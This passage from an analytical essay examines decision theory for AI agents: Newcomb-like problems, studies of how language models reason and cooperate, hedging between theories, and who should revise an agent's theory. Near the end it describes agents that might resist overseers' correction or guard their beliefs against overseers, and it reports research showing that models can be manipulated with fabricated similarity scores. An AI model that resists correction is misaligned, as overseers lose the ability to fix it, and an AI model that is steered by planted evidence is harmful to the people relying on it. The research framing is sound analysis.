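An adversary can also mislead a learner by controlling what goes into its record. For example, a trader might take deposits and return them with a 10% profit. The learner doesn't know whether he is honest, starts by considering every rate of repayment equally likely, and assumes that large deposits are like small ones. After n repayments and no defaults, it puts the chance of another repayment at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A $10,000 deposit would earn $1,000 if he repays it and be lost if he doesn't, so it looks worthwhile once the chance of repayment is above 10/11. Ten repayments raise the learner's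 estimate to 11/12, so a dishonest trader could repay ten small deposits and then keep the $10,000.

A trader who can run a copy of the learner will discover this. He accepts ten deposits of $10, pays $1 of profit on each at a total cost of $10, and then keeps the $10,000.

The learner could protect itself by limiting its deposit to $10 plus whatever profit it has already made from the trader, so that it can't lose more than $10 overall. But an honest trader would then have to complete 73 deals before the learner trusted him with $10,000, and it would have given up large profits in the meantime.

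The standard for bounded inductive agents doesn't protect the learner either. An agent that meets this standard will eventually do at least as well, on average, as it could by taking a safe option it can identify. A single large loss has no effect on an average over endlessly many rounds, so an agent can meet the standard and still hand over the $10,000. To anticipate the fraud, the learner would have to consider what the trader stands to gain, which isn't in the record of his past repayments.

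### What language models say about Newcomb-like problems

Developers train language models partly by rewarding answers that a person or another program approves of, so a model's choices may reflect the views of whoever gives the reward. Oesterheld (2019) analysed an agent whose overseer rewards each act according to its expected utility. Two decision theories then guide the agent, its own and the one the overseer uses to calculate expected utility. Which one describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation. In Newcomb's problem, if the overseer uses causal decision theory and gives the reward before anyone opens the boxes, it always credits two-boxing with $1,000 more than one-boxing, and the agent will learn to two-box however poor the results.

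In 2024 Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of questions to measure how language models reason about such problems. Some questions test competence and have answers that all decision theorists accept, while others test attitudes on matters where theorists disagree. The more competent models of that time tended to favour EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same correlation when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

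Emery Cooper reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. On 13 of the 17 questions in the main count, EDT, its updateless version and FDT all recommend the same answer, so the model wasn't departing from EDT in favour of either of the others. On one of those 13, which resembles the smoking lesion, the model chose the equivalent of not smoking. Only two of the 17 distinguish updateful EDT from the updateless theories, too few to show whether the model leans towards updatelessness.

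Cooper left out another 16 partial disagreements because of how the questions work. In one example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a discussion on LessWrong, an AI assistant notices that a program its user has written will train an agent to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Asked whether the assistant must warn her, the model answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But a supporter of EDT might also say no, for instance because the difference won't matter for her program. Cooper thinks the published score probably included such questions and so made the model look less favourable to EDT than it is.

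### What language models do

Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour instead of opinions by having nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and asked for every decision ten times. When they didn't mention similarity, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. Six models never cooperated at a reported similarity of 0%, cooperated more as it rose, and always cooperated once it reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but never at 100%.

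The models' written reasoning suggests why. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate agent whose choice it couldn't influence, as a causal theorist would. Other models calculated an expected value using the similarity score as the probability that both players would choose alike, which is closer to EDT. They rarely mentioned the common good, and most cooperated because they expected it to maximise their own payoff.

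Such a calculation also requires an assumption about what the other player does when the choices aren't linked. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a similarity of s, if an unlinked player always defects, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is better when s is above 33%. If an unlinked player always does the opposite, cooperating is still worth 3s but defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s), so cooperation is better only when s is above 71%. Most of the models made the first assumption and a few made the second, so two models that both use EDT-style reasoning may act differently given the same similarity score.

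The models were also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. Some cooperated less when the researchers described the same measure in terms of differences instead of similarities. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

This makes such models easy to deceive. Kundu and colleagues told five of them which test the similarity score came from. It made little difference whether the test concerned moral choices, personality or Newcomb-like problems, although agreement on some of these tests is much better evidence than agreement on others. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score came from comparing coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised these scores as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%.

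Letting the models judge similarity themselves didn't solve the problem. When a model read another's answers and explanations on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it usually rated the other as highly similar to itself, even though their answers often differed. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use a fabricated similarity score to manipulate deployed models.

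## Choosing while unsure which decision theory is right

Two people could watch the same daily Newcomb game for years and agree about every payment, but still disagree about what a different choice would have earned on any given day. If results can't settle the dispute, a designer could build the agent without resolving it and let the agent or its makers keep thinking about the question.

### The argument for leaving the theory open

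One participant in the 2012 discussion of *Problematic Problems for TDT* opposed fixing a formal theory early, while people know so little about which problems their agents will face. The participant wanted people and their agents to keep the ability to reason about decision theory as philosophers do today.

Uncertainty is a reason to wait only if changing the agent later can still help, and knowing which problems it will face may not be enough to settle the choice. Suppose designers learn that their agent will face Newcomb's problem next year. Causal and evidential theorists will both tell them to build a one-boxer if the predictor hasn't yet made its forecast, but will give opposite advice if it has. The argument is therefore most useful to designers working before anyone has studied their agent.

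Meanwhile the agent has to act, and on some problems the theories it is considering will disagree.

### Weighing theories by credence

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposes that an agent treat doubt about decision theory much as it treats any other doubt. The agent gives each theory a *credence*, the probability it assigns to the theory being correct. It then multiplies each act's value under each theory by that theory's credence, adds up the results for each act, and chooses the act with the highest total. Nozick suggested a similar sum in 1993, but he thought that EDT and CDT both had force and that the weights measured how much.

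In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing under EDT, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under CDT. If c is the agent's credence in EDT and the rest goes to CDT, it should one-box when

979,000c > 1,000(1 − c),

which means when c is above 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1%. An agent that is 99% sure of CDT therefore takes one box.

This calculation treats every dollar as equally valuable. MacAskill would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 1% chance of $1,000,000, so he would need a credence of about 1%.

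Changing the amount in box A changes the answer.

| Money in box A | Advantage of one-boxing under EDT | Advantage of two-boxing under CDT | Credence in EDT needed to one-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| $98,000 | $882,000 | $98,000 | 10% |
| $490,000 | $490,000 | $490,000 | 50% |
| $882,000 | $98,000 | $882,000 | 90% |

An agent with a credence of 20% in EDT takes one box in the first two rows and both boxes in the last two, even though its beliefs about decision theory are the same in all four. A predictor that knew only which theory the agent thought most likely would get the first two rows wrong.

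MacAskill thinks people already choose in this way. In one case, the transparent box holds a stick of gum, and the opaque box holds enough medicine to save a million lives if the predictor expected one-boxing, and nothing otherwise. He finds it obvious that one should leave the gum. In a second case, the transparent box holds medicine for a million people, and the opaque box holds the same amount of medicine plus the gum if the predictor expected one-boxing, and nothing otherwise. He finds it just as obvious that one should take both boxes. EDT recommends one-boxing in both cases and CDT recommends two-boxing, so neither theory alone yields both judgments. He and several co-authors later ran a study in which people one-boxed more often when the stakes were higher under EDT.

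MacAskill explains another pair of judgments in the same way. Most people think the agent in the smoking lesion problem should smoke, as CDT recommends. In a second case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them and is almost certain that he isn't one, but he believes that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it can't make him a psychopath, so on the usual reading CDT recommends pressing it. Most people think he shouldn't. MacAskill thinks the judgments differ because Paul's life is at stake if EDT is right, while much less is at stake if CDT is.

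MacAskill concludes that the popularity of one-boxing is weak evidence for EDT, since a very small credence in EDT is enough to lead someone to one-box. To test the theories evenly, he puts $10 in the transparent box and $20 or nothing in the opaque one, with a perfect predictor, so that each theory favours its own choice by $10. He once called himself a "stark-raving one-boxer", but feels almost no pull towards one-boxing in this version.

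The method has a less welcome result in the smoking lesion problem. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. The lesion causes cancer 99% of the time, and people without it get cancer 1% of the time. If every smoker had the lesion and no abstainer did, abstaining would be worth $990,000 under EDT and smoking $11,000, the same figures as for one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. An agent with more than 0.1% credence in EDT would therefore give up smoking, although this wouldn't lower its risk of cancer. Adding TDT to the list of theories wouldn't help, because TDT agrees with CDT here and the small credence in EDT would still decide the choice. Yudkowsky would presumably say that the hedging agent gets this case wrong, but MacAskill is willing to accept such results. He imagines a lesion that makes people burst into flames on their 35th birthday,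 and thinks that a woman who has only a whim to smoke on the day before hers should abstain.

### What it is worth to find out

In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues give further arguments for hedging between theories. Suppose box A holds $980,000. One-boxing and two-boxing then have the same expected value under EDT, $990,000, while two-boxing is worth $980,000 more under CDT. Someone with 90% credence in EDT who takes both boxes therefore gives up no expected value if EDT is right, and gains $980,000 if CDT is right. If she followed only EDT, she would have no reason to prefer either choice.

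In another of their arguments, our descendants in the year 10,000 send back a book that proves beyond doubt which decision theory is correct. It costs $5, and the reader will forget its contents as soon as she has chosen. An agent that followed EDT would see no point in buying it, because paying $5 and then one-boxing is worse than one-boxing without paying. An agent that followed CDT would reason the same way about two-boxing. But with lives at stake, refusing to spend $5 seems reckless.

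The credence-weighted method gives the book a price. An agent with 50% credence in each theory will one-box in the ordinary Newcomb problem, so the book changes its choice only if the book supports CDT. The change is then worth $1,000, which makes the book worth 0.5 × $1,000 = $500. An agent that was 99% sure of EDT would pay only $10 for it. With $490,000 in box A, the book is worth $245,000 to the agent with 50% credence in each theory. A designer could use these figures to apply the 2012 argument and judge when further thought about decision theory is worthwhile.

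### The Evidentialist's Wager

"The Evidentialist's Wager" argues that altruists should usually act as EDT recommends, even if they are nearly sure of CDT. In its example, box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a 99% accurate forecast predicted that the agent would take only box B, and none otherwise. Taking only box B saves 8.8 more lives in expectation under EDT, while taking both boxes saves one more under CDT. An agent with 1% credence in EDT weights these gains to 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and so takes both boxes in this case.

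MacAskill and colleagues then add everyone elsewhere in space and time who reasons similarly and faces a similar choice. Under EDT, the agent's choice is evidence about theirs. Suppose one-boxing raises the probability that each of them one-boxes by one percentage point. Each such person adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes under EDT, so 1,025 of them raise the total from 8.8 to 99, just enough to make one-boxing as good as two-boxing at 1% credence in EDT. The stakes under CDT stay the same, because the agent doesn't cause what the others do. MacAskill and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives, so 1,025 seems modest. The same argument favours FDT over CDT, since an FDT agent also takes account of choices linked to its own.

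The wager works only for an agent that cares about those distant people. It also assumes that more of them tend to make the same choice as the agent than the opposite one. If the reverse were true, even EDT would recommend two-boxing. And if the universe is infinite, the number of lives saved may be infinite whatever anyone does, so the argument also needs a principle for comparing infinite totals. MacAskill and colleagues show that the argument succeeds under one leading principle, but admit that every such principle has serious problems.

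### Are the stakes on one scale?

Adding up values across theories makes sense only if the theories measure value in the same unit. This is a well-known problem in ethics, because nobody knows how many lives breaking a moral rule is worth. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is easier in decision theory. EDT and CDT both tell an agent how to pursue what it values and differ only in the probabilities it should use, so an outcome can have the same value in both calculations.

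The paper gives a case in which EDT does not win, to answer critics who might suspect that this scale was chosen to make it win every time. An agent can win money for a good charity, with $10,000 in box A and possibly $20,000 in box B. Its evil twin, who always makes the same choice, plays for half as much and gives his winnings to a charity that does as much harm per dollar as the agent's does good. Two-boxing is worth $10,000 more than one-boxing under CDT. Under EDT, the twin reduces the advantage of one-boxing from $9,600 to $4,800.

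This is a good answer for EDT and CDT, but it doesn't address a problem that updateless theories raise. In counterfactual mugging with a $1,000 prize, paying is worth $450 more than refusing when an agent judges by its prior, and refusing is worth $100 more once the coin has landed heads. If the agent compares those two sums, it pays when its credence in UDT is above 18%. But the agent would lose the $100 only on heads, so before the toss refusing saves $50 on average, and a credence above 10% is enough. Both calculations value a dollar equally, but the first counts the savings from refusing after the toss and the second counts them before it.

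In the Bomb case the difference is much larger. Judged from the prior, a policy of taking Left saves about $100. For an agent looking at the bomb, taking Left costs a life worth $10 million. If the agent compares these amounts directly, it takes Left only when it is more than 99.999% sure of UDT. If it first multiplies the $10 million by the chance that an agent disposed to take Left would face a bomb, the loss shrinks to 10⁻¹⁷ dollars, and almost any credence in UDT is enough to make it take Left. An agent hedging between updateful and updateless theories therefore has to choose a scale for comparing their stakes, and that choice can determine what it does.

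### A theory for choosing theories

Credence-weighting is also a rule for choosing, and someone may doubt it. One rival is *My Favourite Theory*, under which an agent follows whichever theory it thinks most likely and ignores the stakes. An agent that is 51% sure of CDT would then two-box even if box A held only one dollar. If the agent is unsure whether to weight theories by credence or follow its favourite, it seems to need a third rule to decide between them, and a fourth if it doubts the third.

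The credence-weighted rule itself has causal and evidential versions. MacAskill imagines Sophie, who has 51% credence in EDT. She thinks that what typical people do in Newcomb problems is good evidence about which theory is right, and she considers herself typical. One-boxing would save two million lives under either theory, while two-boxing would save one million under EDT and three million under CDT.

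| How Sophie weighs the theories | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| By her present credences | 2.00 million | 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98 million |
| By the credences she would have after each act | 2.00 million | 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 3 = 2.20 million |

In the second row, Sophie would come to believe that CDT is probably right because she took both boxes. So she should take one box under the causal version of the method and both under the evidential version. MacAskill argues from this against EDT, since Sophie would foreseeably save fewer lives by following the evidential version.

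He had two replies to the regress. First, if it is arbitrary to stop after weighing theories once, it is also arbitrary for decision theory to account for uncertainty about facts but no other kind, and nobody gives up decision theory for that reason. Second, the regress often does no harm, because the higher-level rules usually recommend the same act. Where they don't, he thinks there may be no fact about which act is most rational. The second reply is better, though it leaves an agent without guidance in cases such as Sophie's. In the later paper, he and his co-authors call the regress a major challenge and simply assume that it has a solution.

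Soto's objection applies even without a regress. In his view, nobody can use a decision theory to decide which decision theory is correct, because choosing which one to use would already favour an answer. One commentator compares decision theories to values. CDT agents and EDT agents that rewrite themselves end up with different successors, so greater intelligence need not lead them to the same decision theory. Another commentator finds this overstated. People who start from different probabilities don't always come to agree, but they do under many conditions, and the same may be true of reasoning about decisions. The cases in this literature support only limited convergence, since CDT and EDT agents agree about how to prepare for a forecast that has not yet been made, but not about how to respond to one that has.

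### Who can steer an open procedure

An agent that lets arguments change its credences gives some power to whoever supplies the arguments. In Newcomb's problem with the usual sums, an adversary can change a causal theorist's choice without converting her, by raising her credence in EDT from 0.05% to 0.2%. The wager gives an adversary another opening, because claims about distant people who reason alike are easy to make and hard to check. Some of the language models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated because of matching coin tosses.

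An adversary can also exploit a hedging agent by changing the payoffs, without influencing the agent's beliefs. In the Adversarial Offer, a seller puts $3 in each $1 box that she expects the buyer not to take, and she is right 75% of the time. Buying is worth −$0.25 under EDT, but at least one box is worth $0.50 or more under CDT. A hedging agent therefore buys unless its credence in EDT is at least two-thirds. If it is evenly split between the theories, it expects to gain at least 12.5 cents but loses 25 cents on average. If the seller raises the prize to $3.90, buying the better box is worth at least 95 cents under CDT and −2.5 cents under EDT. The agent then buys unless it is at least 97% sure of EDT, and the seller still makes an average of 2.5 cents per sale. An agent with 60% credence in EDT would refuse both offers if it simply followed the theory it thought most likely.

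Hedging between decision theories protects an agent from overlooking high stakes under a theory it doubts, but it also lets a stranger set the stakes of an offer so that a doubted theory determines the agent's choice. The agent could ask who gains from its hearing about those stakes now, as an open-minded agent can when an interested party warns it of a new danger. It could also refuse to change its credences during a negotiation, or discount any offer whose stakes look tailored to influence it. It would need to adopt these rules in advance, and an adversary who had read them would look for arguments that got around them.

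Bad arguments can also arise without an adversary. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether people must solve "metaphilosophy", the question of how philosophical problems get solved, before they can trust AIs with such problems. It also discusses whether AI systems' philosophical competence will lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science, and how much to fear extremely persuasive AI. People can check code by running it and mathematics by verifying the proof, but nobody has a comparable way to check an argument that one should pay Omega.

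### Who should do the revising

An agent allowed to revise its own decision theory can do so quickly and without supervision. In its early years, the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) imagined an AI that would improve its own parts until it was far more capable than people. One recent questioner wondered why such an AI couldn't repair its decision theory too, since if people could notice that a theory left an agent open to exploitation, the AI could as well.

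Yudkowsky answers that the AI would judge the repair by the theory it started with. He illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. An agent that follows a theory in the TDT and UDT family could predictably refuse any offer below $9.99. A CDT agent would offer $9.99 and keep one cent. It would also build a successor with the same weakness, because it would see no way for its choice of successor to influence a policy its opponent had already settled on. Michael Cohen, who argued the opposing case to him in 2018, asked how the opponent could tell which agents were a CDT agent's successors, since almost any later agent might count as one. He also thought that the first very powerful AI could prevent any such opponent from existing. These are fair doubts about how often the weakness would matter, but they don't show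 that a CDT agent would remove it.

An agent whose decision procedure endorses itself sees no reason to replace it, and may treat an overseer's attempt to do so as damage. An agent that hedges between decision theories may also resist correction. If it values later changes in its credences only when they come from good reasoning, it has a motive to guard those credences against persuasion it doesn't trust, which may include persuasion by its overseers.

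In 2012 Yudkowsky also objected to asking an AI to answer a philosophical question that its makers can't answer themselves. He thought such questions were hard because nobody knows which procedure would produce the right answer, and that more computing power wouldn't provide one. A participant in the recent discussion argued nearly the opposite, that a powerful AI should work on philosophy before it relies on any particular decision theory, because any theory people settle on may have a flaw. The participant admitted that an AI could do the philosophy badly, for instance by simulating a rival for so long that it gave the rival a reason to commit first.

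Designers could instead let the agent revise its decision theory within limits. Yudkowsky thought that a first powerful AI might safely use CDT if it had one bounded task, thought only about things near in space, time and probability, and couldn't freely rewrite itself. He added that its makers should still understand the more sophisticated theory they had decided not to use, so that they knew what the limits had to prevent. Another kind of limit could depend on how much it would be worth to know which theory is right. The agent could act alone when its theories agree or when that value is small, and ask for help when it is large. An agent split evenly between EDT and CDT would then settle the ordinary Newcomb problem alone, but ask for help if box A held $490,000.

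Stopping to ask is not always neutral, though. An agent that hesitates when Omega asks for $100 has not paid, and Omega will take this into account on tails. An agent that does nothing until it knows which theory is right is, in effect, following one of the theories in dispute.

The last option is for people to revise the AI's decision theory. One proposal is that an AI should avoid acts that depend on a decision theory its overseers might reject on reflection, and should help them work out which theory they accept. This leaves more time to correct a mistake than the other arrangements do. But people accept bad philosophical arguments too, and the order in which they encounter arguments can affect what they conclude. One critic of AI systems that depend on human approval expects them to fall behind systems that don't wait for it.

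An agent is also harder to predict if humans can revise its decision procedure. Someone who has only the agent's program can run it to see how the agent would reconsider a choice, but not to find out what a committee of overseers will decide next month. This hinders a thief, but it equally hinders a trading partner who wants to know whether the agent will keep a bargain. To earn the partner's trust, the overseers would have to publish the conditions under which they would change the procedure, and the thief could read them too.
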